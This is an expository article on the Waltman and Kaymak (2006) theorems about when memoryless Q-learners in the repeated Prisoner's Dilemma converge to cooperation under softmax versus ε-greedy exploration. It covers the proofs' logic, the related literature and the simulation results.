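# Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration and collusion in the Prisoner's Dilemma: the Waltman and Kaymak result and its extensions

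## The game, the learning rule and two ways to explore

Q-learning is a method by which a computer program learns the value of its actions through trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of each action's value, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects that estimate after receiving the payoff. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in his 1989 doctoral thesis for a single learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed. When two Q-learners play a game against each other, each one's environment changes as the other learns, which makes their eventual behavior much harder to predict.

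In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, proved that two Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds can settle on mutual cooperation when they play the game repeatedly. Whether they do depends on the payoffs and on how they explore, that is, how they come to try an action that currently looks worse. Waltman and Kaymak came to the question from simulations of competing firms, in which Q-learners cooperated more than the usual theory seemed to allow.

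### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a prosecutor who makes the same offer to two bank robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of a minor offense. Staying silent is cooperation with the accomplice, and confessing is defection.

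Four letters describe any such game. A player receives u for cooperating against a defector, v when both defect, w when both cooperate, and z for defecting against a cooperator. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if z > w > v > u. One set of numbers that Waltman and Kaymak used in their simulations is 0, 1, 9 and 10:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | w = 9 | u = 0 |
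| **Defect** | z = 10 | v = 1 |

The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same table. Waltman and Kaymak add a second condition, 2v < z + u < 2w. The right-hand inequality means that two players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. With these payoffs, taking turns would earn each player an average of 5 per round, compared with 9 from cooperating.

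Defection yields a payoff of 10 instead of 9 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. It is therefore the dominant action, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 9.

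Repetition can change this if the players remember past rounds. The strategy tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Against it, a player who always defects earns 10 once and then 1 in every later round, while a player who always cooperates earns 9 in every round. The threat of this punishment leads a player who cares enough about later rounds to cooperate, and two players using tit-for-tat can be in equilibrium.

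Players who remember nothing cannot make that threat. Such a player can only choose a fixed probability p of cooperating in every round. Against this opponent, cooperating earns 9p on average and defecting earns 10p + (1 − p) = 9p + 1. Defecting therefore earns 1 more for every value of p, and a player's current choice doesn't affect what the opponent does later. Mutual defection in every round is then also the only Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Waltman and Kaymak picked this setting partly because it seemed the hardest one for cooperation.

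"Memoryless" here means only that the learners cannot condition a choice on what happened in the previous round. They still keep estimates that reflect past payoffs.

### The learning rule

Q-learning in general keeps an estimate, or Q-value, for every combination of a state and an action, and counts both the immediate payoff and the estimated future payoffs that the next state offers. A discount factor γ sets the weight of the future. For a learner without memory there is only one state, and its action cannot move it to a better or worse one. Waltman and Kaymak therefore set γ to 0, which leaves one Q-value per action and a short update:

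Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αr

Here a is the action just played, r is the resulting payoff, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest payoff. The Q-value of the other action does not change.

Suppose that α = 0.5 and that a learner starts with Q(cooperate) = 6 and Q(defect) = 4.

- In the first round both players cooperate. The learner receives 9, and Q(cooperate) becomes 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5.
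- In the second round the learner explores and defects against a cooperator. It receives 10, and Q(defect) becomes 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. Cooperation still looks better, by half a point.
- In the third round the learner cooperates and the opponent defects. The payoff is 0, and Q(cooperate) drops to 3.75.

The learner now prefers defection. With α = 1, the same three payoffs would have left Q(cooperate) at 0 and Q(defect) at 10, because each Q-value would equal the latest payoff from its action.

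The learner never uses the payoff table or calculates what the other action would have earned in the same round. It may not even have information that an opponent exists. The Q-value of 7 for defection comes from an encounter with a cooperator, and it stays the same until the learner defects again, even if the opponent's behaviour has changed since. Comparing two Q-values can therefore mean comparing payoffs earned against different behaviour, whereas the dominance argument compares both actions against the same behaviour.

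### Two ways to explore

A learner that always took the action with the higher Q-value might never find out that the other one had become better. Two common rules address this. Under ε-greedy exploration, the learner picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. With two actions, half of the random draws pick the action with the higher Q-value, so the learner plays the other one with probability ε/2.

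Softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, gives every action a probability that rises with its Q-value:

Pr(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T)

The sum runs over all actions b. The parameter T is the temperature. At a high temperature the choice is close to random, and as T approaches 0 the learner almost always takes the action with the higher Q-value. With two actions, the probability of the less preferred one depends only on T and on the Q-gap, the difference between the two Q-values:

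Pr(less preferred action) = 1 / (1 + exp(Q-gap/T))

The payoff table above supplies a small gap and a large one. A learner that values defection at 1 and cooperation at 0 has a Q-gap of 1. If it values cooperation at 9 and defection at 1, the gap is 8. The probabilities of playing the less preferred action are then:

| Exploration rule | Q-gap of 1 | Q-gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
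| ε-greedy, ε = 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.27 | 0.00034 |
| Softmax, T = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.00000011 |

An ε-greedy learner makes a mistake with a large estimated loss just as often as one with a small estimated loss. Under softmax with T = 1, the mistake with the smaller estimated loss is about 800 times as likely as the other. Halving the temperature raises that ratio to about a million, whereas halving ε leaves the ε-greedy ratio at exactly one. Reducing exploration therefore has different effects under the two rules, even though both approach the same learner, which never explores.

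### States that last

Two learners that have stopped exploring can keep cooperating or keep defecting. If both have Q-values of 9 for cooperation and 1 for defection, both cooperate and receive 9, so nothing changes. If both have Q-values of 1 for defection and 0 for cooperation, both defect and receive 1, so again nothing changes. Each configuration is an absorbing state, which means the learners never leave it unless one of them explores. Which one a pair ends up in depends on where it started.

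A little exploration makes escape possible, and the question becomes where the pair spends its time in the long run. A system with just two states, A and B, shows how to work this out. Let a be the probability of leaving A in any one round and b the probability of leaving B. Over a long run, moves from A to B must be as frequent as moves from B to A. If the system spends a share P of its time in A, this means that P × a = (1 − P) × b, and so

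P = b / (a + b)

As exploration shrinks, a and b both go to 0, and the share of time spent in A depends on how fast each does so. If one player's mistake is enough to leave A, but leaving B takes a mistake by both players at once, then a = ε and b = ε². The share of time in A is then ε/(1 + ε), which is 9% at ε = 0.1, 1% at ε = 0.01, and 0 in the limit. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run share does not go to zero as exploration shrinks to zero, so here B is stochastically stable and A is not. If instead a = ε and b = 3ε, the share of A is three quarters at every ε, and both states are stochastically stable.

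Under softmax, both the number of mistakes and how bad they look to the player matter. If the probability of leaving A is exp(−3/T) and the probability of leaving B is exp(−2/T), the share of A is 73% at T = 1 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. This share approaches 100% as T approaches zero, because the mistakes needed to leave A look worse than those needed to leave B. Waltman and Kaymak refer to evolutionary game theory for methods of this kind, in particular to the 1993 papers by Young and by Kandori, Mailath and Rob.

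The order of the two limits matters. The definition first lets the game run forever at a fixed level of exploration, and only then lets exploration shrink. It doesn't specify how long the players may stay in one state. If the probability of leaving a state is ε² per round, a pair with ε = 0.001 will stay there for a million rounds on average, and an experiment of ordinary length may end before they leave.

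### What experiments had found before 2006

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had Q-learners play against tit-for-tat and against one another. They varied how much history the learners could see, how they stored it, and how long they explored. Every learner found the best reply to tit-for-tat. Learners did less well against each other, and those with longer histories and longer exploration did best. According to Waltman and Kaymak, the memoryless learners always learned to defect.

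Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2014) later showed in *Cooperation-Eliciting Prisoner's Dilemma Payoffs for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this finding depended partly on the payoffs. They ran memoryless ε-greedy learners with u = 0, v = 1 and z = 100. Raising w from 10 to 99 increased the share of rounds with mutual cooperation from 1% to 73%.

Littman and Stone (2001) ran the other experiment with memoryless learners, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*. Their payoffs were 0, 1, 3 and 5, and their learners used ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. With a single state, a positive discount factor adds the same future term to both actions' targets, so it favours neither. Averaged across 100 runs, a learner earned 1.179 per round over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds. Two players who mean to defect but cooperate by accident 5% of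 the time would earn about 1.15, so random exploration alone accounts for nearly all of the excess over the mutual-defection payoff of 1. A learner that remembered its own last action earned 2.947 against tit-for-tat, close to the 3 for full cooperation. Q-learning could evidently learn to cooperate when an opponent punished defection and the learner could connect the punishment with its own earlier action.

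Other experiments did find cooperation between learners. Kimbrough and Lu (2005), in *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, gave each player a memory of the previous round and let pairs play 200,000 rounds, 100 times for each set of payoffs. In one family of games they fixed u at 0 and w at 3 and raised v, with z always equal to 3 + v. The share of mutual cooperation in the last 100 rounds was:

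| v | ε-greedy | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94% | 93% |
| 1 | 57% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 35% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 78% |
| 2 | 1% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% |

The two exploration rules give similar results at the ends of this table but very different ones in the middle, although Kimbrough and Lu describe the results as in essential agreement. The softmax learners switched to ε-greedy exploration once the temperature had dropped below 0.01, which on their schedule happened after about 62,000 rounds, so the counted rounds in the softmax column, which came long afterwards, were also played with ε-greedy exploration. With Littman and Stone's payoffs, both players cooperated in 35% of the final rounds in the ε-greedy runs, against 8% in the softmax runs. Because these players remembered one round, mutual cooperation could have been an equilibrium for them, so their behaviour did not contradict game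 theory in the way that cooperation between memoryless learners would.

In a Cournot model, competing firms each choose how much to produce, and all of them earn more if they all produce less. In simulations that Waltman and Kaymak first presented in 2004, Q-learning firms reduced their output, though usually by less than would have been most profitable. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), they call this behaviour collusive, though the term is disputed, and stress that it can emerge without a punishment mechanism or communication between the firms.

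### Why convergence seemed to imply defection

According to a standard argument, this kind of cooperation could not last. Waltman and Kaymak credit the argument, given below, to *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002).

1. A learner's environment changes only because the other player is learning. Once learning has converged, each player faces a stationary environment.
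2. In a stationary environment, Q-learning converges to optimal behaviour.
3. Optimal behaviour against an opponent whose strategy no longer changes is a best response to that strategy.
4. Each player's strategy is therefore a best response to the other's, and such a pair of strategies is by definition a Nash equilibrium.

For memoryless learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so the argument leaves no room for any other resting point.

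The second premise rests on a theorem about single learners. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2010) lists its conditions. The learner must store a separate value for each action in each state and keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. Its learning rates must also shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A constant learning rate of 0.1 or 0.2, as in the experiments above, violates the last condition. A constant rate is enough in a deterministic environment, but an opponent that explores at random makes the environment non-deterministic.

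In a 2001 paper that Kimbrough and Lu discuss, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray had already proved that another type of reinforcement learner can converge to outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. Their players judge each payoff against an aspiration level that adjusts with experience. No such proof existed for ordinary Q-learning. The argument was consistent with the defection that Sandholm and Crites and then Littman and Stone had observed, but it implied that the Cournot firms should not have been able to behave as they did. The 2006 theorem shows that, under a precise definition of convergence, the argument's conclusion is false for some payoffs when the learners explore by softmax.

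## The 2006 theorem: softmax learners can cooperate, ε-greedy learners defect

Waltman and Kaymak proved one theorem for each exploration rule. Both theorems concern two Q-learners that play the same Prisoner's Dilemma forever, under three assumptions:

1. The learners have no memory of earlier rounds, so each keeps only two Q-values.
2. The learning rate α is 1. Each Q-value therefore equals the payoff that its action earned the last time the learner took it.
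3. The learners almost never explore. The temperature T, or the exploration probability ε, stays constant while the game runs, and the theorems describe the limit as that constant approaches 0.

Waltman and Kaymak chose the second assumption to make a proof feasible. They note that experimenters typically used lower rates, such as 0.2 or 0.5.

In Waltman and Kaymak's definition, a learner's strategy converges to an action if the probability of taking that action in round t approaches 1 as t goes to infinity. A pair converges to mutual cooperation if both strategies converge to cooperating. A learner with a temperature T above 0 never stops exploring, so the probability stays slightly below 1, and Waltman and Kaymak evaluate it in the limit as T approaches 0. The definition does not require the Q-values to be accurate. It also allows a pair to leave mutual cooperation repeatedly, as long as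 the share of time it spends elsewhere approaches 0. Waltman and Kaymak consider this close to how experimenters usually establish convergence, and they warn that their results may not hold under other definitions.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 covers softmax exploration. The pair converges to mutual cooperation if and only if

w − v > 2(v − u)

and to mutual defection if and only if w − v < 2(v − u). If the two sides are equal, the pair converges to neither, and the long-run probability of mutual cooperation is 1/3.

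Theorem 2 covers ε-greedy exploration. The pair converges to mutual defection whatever the payoffs are.

The left side of the condition, w − v, is a player's gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The term v − u on the right is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting. The condition holds when v is less than a third of the way from u to w. The payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), in the order u, v, w, z, meet it easily, because 1 is a ninth of the way from 0 to 9. The payoffs (0, 3, 6, 10) fail it, because 3 is halfway from 0 to 6. Littman and Stone's payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 lie exactly on the boundary, but their learners used ε-greedy exploration, for which the boundary doesn't matter.

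### Sixteen states, two of which last

With α = 1, a player's Q-value for cooperation is w if the opponent cooperated the last time the player did, and u if the opponent defected. Its Q-value for defection is likewise either z or v. The last round has four possible combinations of actions, and each combination fixes the Q-values of the two actions just played. Each player's other Q-value can be one of two numbers, so the pair can be in 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states, which Waltman and Kaymak label m1 to m16.

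The next state depends only on the current state and the players' current actions, so the sequence of states is a Markov chain. When T is above 0, both players take each action with positive probability, and the chain can get from any state to any other. It therefore has a single long-run distribution over the 16 states, wherever it starts.

Because z > w > v > u, a player prefers cooperation only if its Q-value for cooperation is w and its Q-value for defection is v. It has these Q-values when its opponent cooperated the last time the player cooperated and defected the last time the player defected.

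If neither player explores, each state leads to one next state, and only two states, m1 and m16, are absorbing. In m1, both players have just cooperated and have Q-values of w for cooperation and v for defection. In m16, both have just defected and have Q-values of u for cooperation and v for defection. From any of the other 14 states, the players reach m1 or m16 within four rounds.

The proof shows in four steps that the long-run probability of these 14 states goes to 0 as mistakes become rarer. A mistake here means that a player takes the action it does not prefer. The pair can enter seven of the states (m2, m3, m4, m7, m8, m10 and m12) only if at least one player makes a mistake, so their probability goes to 0. Without a mistake, the pair can enter m5, m9 and m13 only from those seven, so their probability goes to 0 as well. The same reasoning then applies to m14 and m15, and finally to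 m6 and m11. This leaves all the probability on m1 and m16, and the theorems depend on how the pair moves between those two.

### How one defection ends cooperation

Suppose that the payoffs are (0, 1, 9, 10) and that the pair is in m1. Player 2 explores by defecting once, and nobody makes another mistake. The Q-values in the table are those after each round, with the value of cooperation first:

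| Round | State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's Q-values | Player 2's Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |
| 1 | m5 | Cooperates | Defects (explores) | 0, 1 | 9, 10 |
| 2 | m15 | Defects | Defects | 0, 1 | 9, 1 |
| 3 | m11 | Defects | Cooperates | 0, 10 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | m16 | Defects | Defects | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In round 1, Player 1 cooperates and earns 0, while Player 2 defects and earns 10. Defection now has the higher Q-value for both players, because Player 1 earned nothing by cooperating and Player 2 earned more than the 9 it had been getting from cooperation. In round 2, they both defect and earn 1. Player 2's Q-value for defection drops back to 1, while its Q-value for cooperation is still 9, so it cooperates again in round 3. Player 1's Q-value for cooperation is still 0, so it defects and Player 2 earns 0. From round 4 on, defection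 has the higher Q-value for both players.

Player 2 goes back to cooperating after a single round of mutual defection, but Player 1 does not. If Player 1 had cooperated by mistake in round 3, both would have earned 9 and the pair would have returned to m1. At T = 0.5, this mistake has a probability of 12%, because Player 1's Q-gap in that round is only 1. As T approaches 0, so does this probability, and a lone defection becomes almost certain to end cooperation.

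If both players defect in m1, they both cooperate in the next round. Each earns 1 from the joint defection, which was already its Q-value for defection, so the pair moves to m13, where the Q-values are the same as in m1.

### Why it takes two to start cooperating

Suppose the pair is in m16 and Player 1 cooperates alone. It earns 0, which was already its Q-value for cooperation, so its Q-values don't change and it goes back to defecting. Player 2 earns 10 and raises its Q-value for defection from 1 to 10. In the next round, both defect, this Q-value drops back to 1, and the pair is in m16 again.

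If both players cooperate by mistake in the same round, each earns 9. Their Q-values for cooperation rise from 0 to 9 and their Q-values for defection are still 1, so the pair is in m1 after a single round.

The players cannot leave mutual defection by cooperating one at a time, because a player's Q-value for cooperation rises from u to w only in a round in which both cooperate. Before the first such round after a spell in m16, both players have a Q-value of u for cooperation and prefer to defect. Leaving mutual defection therefore requires both to make a mistake in the same round, whereas one player's mistake is enough to leave mutual cooperation.

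### Comparing the two rates

Under softmax exploration, whether mutual defection prevails depends on the Q-gap as well as the number of mistakes, because the probability of a mistake is close to exp(−Q-gap/T) when the gap is several times the temperature T. If only the number of mistakes mattered, mutual defection would always prevail.

In m16, each player has a Q-gap of v − u. The two players choose independently, so the probability that both cooperate by mistake is about

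exp(−(v − u)/T) × exp(−(v − u)/T) = exp(−2(v − u)/T)

In m1, each player has a Q-gap of w − v. Either player can end cooperation, which makes the probability of a lone defection about

2 exp(−(w − v)/T)

The long-run share of time in m1, P, is the probability of entering m1 divided by the sum of the probabilities of entering and leaving it. This gives

P = 1 / (1 + 2 exp(−D/T)), where D = (w − v) − 2(v − u)

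If D is positive, the exponential goes to 0 as T falls, and P approaches 1. If D is negative, the exponential grows without limit, and P approaches 0. If D is 0, the exponential equals 1 at every temperature, and P = 1/3 because of the factor of 2. That factor appears because either player can end cooperation alone, while starting it requires both.

Waltman and Kaymak's own proof starts from the exact balance of flows into and out of m1. Besides m16, the pair can enter m1 from m13, m14 and m15, and the proof must show that these routes do not matter. One of them is the rescue described above, in which cooperation resumes from m15. It requires a player to make a further mistake after the lone defection, so such returns become negligible compared with lone defections as T goes to 0.

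Under ε-greedy exploration, each player makes a mistake with probability ε/2. Both make one at once with probability ε²/4, and at least one player defects in m1 with probability about ε. The share of time in m1 is therefore about ε/4, which goes to 0 as ε does. This expression does not depend on the payoffs, which is why Theorem 2 holds for every Prisoner's Dilemma.

The next table applies both comparisons, using the exact choice probabilities:

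| Exploration and payoffs | Chance per round in m16 that both cooperate | Chance per round in m1 that one defects alone | Long-run share of m1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 0.5, (0, 1, 9, 10) | 1.4% | 0.000023% | over 99.99% |
| Softmax, T = 0.5, (0, 3, 6, 10) | 0.00061% | 0.49% | 0.12% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.01, either set | 0.0025% | 1.0% | 0.25% |

With the first set of payoffs, softmax learners that are defecting start to cooperate by chance within about a hundred rounds. Once they cooperate, one defects alone about once in 4.4 million rounds. With the second set, they take about 160,000 rounds to try cooperating at the same time, and the resulting cooperation lasts about 200 rounds. The ε-greedy learners take 40,000 rounds, and their cooperation lasts about 100.

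### What a mistake costs

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how populations of simple players settle on conventions, has a general way to express this comparison. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2017) defines the cost of a mistake as the speed at which its probability vanishes as choice becomes less random. If the probability behaves like exp(−c/T), the cost is c. The costs of successive mistakes add up, and the series with the lowest total cost is the most likely. Under the logit rule, the economists' name for softmax choice, the cost of a mistake is the payoff the player gives up by making it. If all mistakes are equally likely, each has a cost of 1.

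Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, apply the same idea to Q-learning. A softmax mistake costs its Q-gap, and an ε-greedy mistake costs 1. At α = 1, the two theorems then reduce to a comparison of two costs:

| | Cost of leaving cooperation | Cost of leaving defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Softmax** | w − v | 2(v − u) |
| **ε-greedy** | 1 | 2 |

The state that costs more to leave is the stochastically stable one.

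Hwang and Rey-Bellet's players choose according to the payoffs their actions would earn, whereas Q-learners use estimates of those payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a logit player that knew the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10) would see that defecting against a cooperator earns 10 instead of 9, so it would lose nothing by leaving mutual cooperation. The Q-learner in m1 has a Q-value of 1 for defection, so it behaves as if defecting meant a loss of 8. Softmax choice therefore sustains cooperation here only if the learner's estimate for defection is also wrong.

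Xu and Zhao write that softmax exploration "inherently favors collusive outcomes", because the competitive action has a very low Q-value when the players are colluding. This is true if w − v is large compared with v − u. With the payoffs (0, 4, 6, 10), however, the Q-gap is 2 in mutual cooperation and 4 in mutual defection. The total Q-gap to overcome is then 8 for leaving defection and 2 for leaving cooperation, a ratio of four to one, compared with two to one under ε-greedy exploration. Relative to ε-greedy exploration, softmax exploration favors the state with the larger Q-gap, and the payoffs determine which state that is.

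Some game theorists in 2006 would not have been surprised that the long-run outcome depends so heavily on the form of exploration. The 1993 papers by Young and by Kandori, Mailath and Rob had obtained sharp predictions by adding rare mistakes to a process with several lasting states. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) showed that those predictions relied on the assumption that mistakes become rare at the same speed in every state. Without that assumption, a suitable choice of mistake rates can make any long-run outcome of the mistake-free process survive, at least approximately. A prediction can reverse if the mistake rate is ε in one state and a different power of ε in another, but multiplying the rate in one state by a constant has no essential effect.

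Theorem 1 fits this pattern exactly. Let ε = exp(−(v − u)/T) be the approximate probability that one player makes a mistake in m16. The corresponding probability in m1 is ε^k, where k = (w − v)/(v − u). Leaving defection requires two mistakes, with probability about ε², while leaving cooperation requires one, with probability about 2ε^k. Cooperation survives if k > 2, which is Waltman and Kaymak's condition. The payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10) give k = 8, and (0, 3, 6, 10) give k = 1.

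Bergin and Lipman concluded that anyone using such a model must justify its mistake rates. They considered it natural for players to experiment less when they are earning high payoffs. Softmax exploration is a specific rule of this kind, and programmers were already using it for reasons unrelated to cooperation, so Waltman and Kaymak did not have to invent mistake rates to get their result. But the result requires the probability of a mistake to fall steeply as its estimated loss rises, so it does not extend to learners that merely explore rarely.

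### Why the temptation to defect does not matter

The condition does not include z, the payoff a player gets for defecting against a cooperator. This seems odd, since z is what makes defection tempting, and it is central to the usual theory of repeated games. For example, if players with a memory respond to any defection by defecting forever, cooperation is worthwhile only if a player's discount factor is at least (z − w)/(z − v). With the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), this threshold is 1/9, and raising z to 17 raises it to 1/2.

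For the memoryless softmax learners, the same increase leaves the condition unchanged. A player's Q-value for defection is z only if its last defection was against a cooperator. In m1 and m16, both players last defected against a defector, so their Q-value for defection is v, and z does not affect whether they leave either state. With α = 1, a single defection against a cooperator is enough to end cooperation. After that, z matters only in that it is greater than w, so the player defects again in the next round.

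At a temperature above 0, the size of z slightly affects the path out of cooperation. In m5, the player that has just explored has a Q-gap of z − w, so a larger z makes that player less likely to return to cooperation by mistake right away. This effect vanishes as the temperature approaches 0.

### Where the argument for Nash equilibrium fails

By Theorem 1, softmax learners with the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10) can converge to an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium. This contradicts the standard argument that learners that have converged must be in a Nash equilibrium, so one of the argument's steps must be wrong.

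The first step, that converged learners face a stationary environment, is very nearly true. At T = 0.5, a player in m1 faces an opponent that defects about once in nine million rounds. The optimal response is to defect every time and earn 10. The player cooperates instead because its Q-value for defection is 1.

That estimate was correct when the player acquired it, in a round in which both players defected and defection earned 1. The opponent has since switched to cooperation, but the estimate stays at 1 until the player defects again, which softmax exploration makes extremely rare because the estimate is so low.

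The argument therefore fails at the step from a stationary environment to optimal behavior. That step requires the learner to keep trying every action while the environment stays the same. In m1, the trial that would correct the learner's estimate also changes the environment. When Player 2 defects, its Q-value for defection jumps from 1 to 10, but Player 1's Q-value for cooperation falls from 9 to 0 in the same round. By the time Player 2 defects again to collect another 10, Player 1 is defecting too.

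Mutual defection can persist without such an error. In m16, a player's Q-value for cooperation is 0, which is what the player would earn by cooperating. If only one player explores, the payoff matches the estimate, so that player's behavior doesn't change.

If ε-greedy learners reach m1, they hold the same outdated estimate, a Q-value of 1 for defection. But they still try defection at a fixed rate, however low its Q-value, about once every 100 rounds between the two of them at ε = 0.01, so cooperation doesn't last. The standard argument's conclusion happens to be right for these learners.

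Softmax learners leave mutual cooperation infinitely often at any temperature above 0, so a defender of the argument could reply that they have not really converged. But with α = 1 and constant exploration, Q-values never settle permanently in mutual defection either. If convergence means that learning has stopped for good, the argument doesn't apply to these learners and cannot explain why some of them defect. In Waltman and Kaymak's sense of convergence, the argument does apply, and its conclusion is false for some payoffs. One such case is enough to show that Q-learning can converge to behavior that is not a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't show how common this is. Under these assumptions, such convergence requires both softmax exploration and a sufficiently low v.

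### What depends on a learning rate of 1

The short path from m1 to m16 exists because one payoff completely replaces an old estimate, which would not happen with α = 0.5. Suppose both players have Q-values of 9 for cooperation and 1 for defection, and Player 2 defects alone. Its Q-value for defection rises only to 5.5, and Player 1's Q-value for cooperation falls only to 4.5, so both still prefer cooperation. However, Player 2's Q-gap shrinks from 8 to 3.5. At T = 0.5, this raises the probability that it defects in the next round from about one in nine million to about one in 1,100.

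Starting cooperation can also become harder when α is small. With α = 0.05, one round of joint cooperation raises both players' Q-values for cooperation from 0 to 0.45, still below defection's value of 1. A single round is enough to lift cooperation above defection only if α exceeds (v − u)/(w − u), which is 1/9 for these payoffs.

A lower learning rate thus changes both the number of mistakes needed and how unlikely each one is. It also allows many more than 16 combinations of Q-values, so the proof does not carry over directly. The exact condition w − v > 2(v − u) applies to α = 1, and Dolgopolov's 2024 extension covers other rates. Softmax learners cooperate because they seldom test an outdated low estimate, which does not itself require α = 1. But this effect can disappear when learning becomes very slow. According to *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011),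 softmax learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma always end up at a single rest point in the limit as α approaches 0.

### What depends on infinite time

If the temperature were 0 from the start, instead of approaching 0 only after the number of rounds has gone to infinity, the initial state would determine the outcome. Three of the 16 states (m1, m4 and m13) would lead to permanent cooperation and the other 13 to permanent defection, for any payoffs that satisfy z > w > v > u. The condition on the payoffs compares rare mistakes, so it has an effect only if the learners have time to make them.

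How much time they need depends strongly on the temperature. For the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), the averages are:

| Temperature | Rounds in m16 per joint attempt to cooperate | Rounds in m1 per lone defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 4.4 million |
| 0.25 | 3,100 | 39 trillion |
| 0.1 | 490 million | 3 × 10³⁴ |

At T = 0.5, learners that start out defecting soon cooperate and keep cooperating for millions of rounds, so an ordinary simulation can show what the theorem predicts. At T = 0.1, the long-run share of cooperation is even closer to 100%, but a pair that starts out defecting would almost certainly still be defecting after a million rounds.

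Near the boundary, the prediction loses its practical meaning. For example, the payoffs (0, 2, 6.1, 10) satisfy the condition by only 0.1. The learners would need a temperature of about 0.035 to spend 90% of the time in m1, and at that temperature they both try to cooperate about once in 10⁵⁰ rounds.

ε-greedy learners with α = 1 reach the limiting outcome much sooner. A pair that starts in mutual cooperation leaves it after about 100 rounds with ε = 0.01, and after about 10,000 with ε = 0.0001. Softmax learners with suitable payoffs can also reach the predicted outcome in a reasonable time if the temperature starts high and falls gradually. The temperature then passes through a range in which joint attempts to cooperate are still frequent but lone defections are already rare. Waltman and Kaymak lowered the temperature in this way in their simulations.

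## The 2006 simulations: slower learning and gradually fading exploration

Both theorems assume a learning rate of 1 and a constant, near-zero level of exploration over an infinite number of rounds. Experimenters usually use slower learners that explore a lot at first and less later, so Waltman and Kaymak also simulated such learners to find out how well the theorems describe them.

### The design

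In each run, two memoryless Q-learners played the same Prisoner's Dilemma for 500,000 rounds, which Waltman and Kaymak found necessary for reliable results. They combined four fixed learning rates (0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 1.00) with four sets of payoffs and the two exploration rules. This gave 32 settings, and they did 50 runs of each. Exploration faded during a run according to

T = 10 · 0.999994^t for softmax and ε = 0.99999^t for ε-greedy,

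where t is the number of the round. The table shows what these formulas imply. The percentages are the chance that a player takes the action it does not prefer.

| Round | T | Softmax, Q-gap of 1 | Softmax, Q-gap of 8 | ε | ε-greedy, any Q-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 48% | 31% | 1 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 45% | 19% | 0.37 | 18% |
| 200,000 | 3.0 | 42% | 6.6% | 0.14 | 6.8% |
| 300,000 | 1.7 | 35% | 0.78% | 0.050 | 2.5% |
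| 400,000 | 0.91 | 25% | 0.015% | 0.018 | 0.92% |
| 500,000 | 0.50 | 12% | 0.00001% | 0.0067 | 0.34% |

Under softmax, a mistake that loses a lot of payoff is almost as likely as one that loses little at the start of the run, but far less likely by the end. At the end of the run, an ε-greedy player still tries its less preferred action about once in 300 rounds.

Waltman and Kaymak do not state the initial Q-values, but they probably had little effect. Both players take both actions often in the early rounds, and even at α = 0.05 an initial value retains less than 1% of its weight after 100 updates.

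For each setting, Waltman and Kaymak counted the runs in which both players cooperated in round 500,000. In the remaining runs, both players almost always defected. The next table gives these counts, out of 50, beside what the theorems predict for α = 1:

| Payoffs (u, v, w, z) | Exploration | Prediction for α = 1 | α = 1.00 | α = 0.50 | α = 0.20 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 9, 10) | Softmax | Cooperation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
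| (0, 2, 9, 10) | Softmax | Cooperation | 49 | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 6, 10) | Softmax | Tie: cooperation in a third | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 6, 10) | Softmax | Defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 9, 10) | ε-greedy | Defection | 0 | 1 | 30 | 48 |
| (0, 2, 9, 10) | ε-greedy | Defection | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
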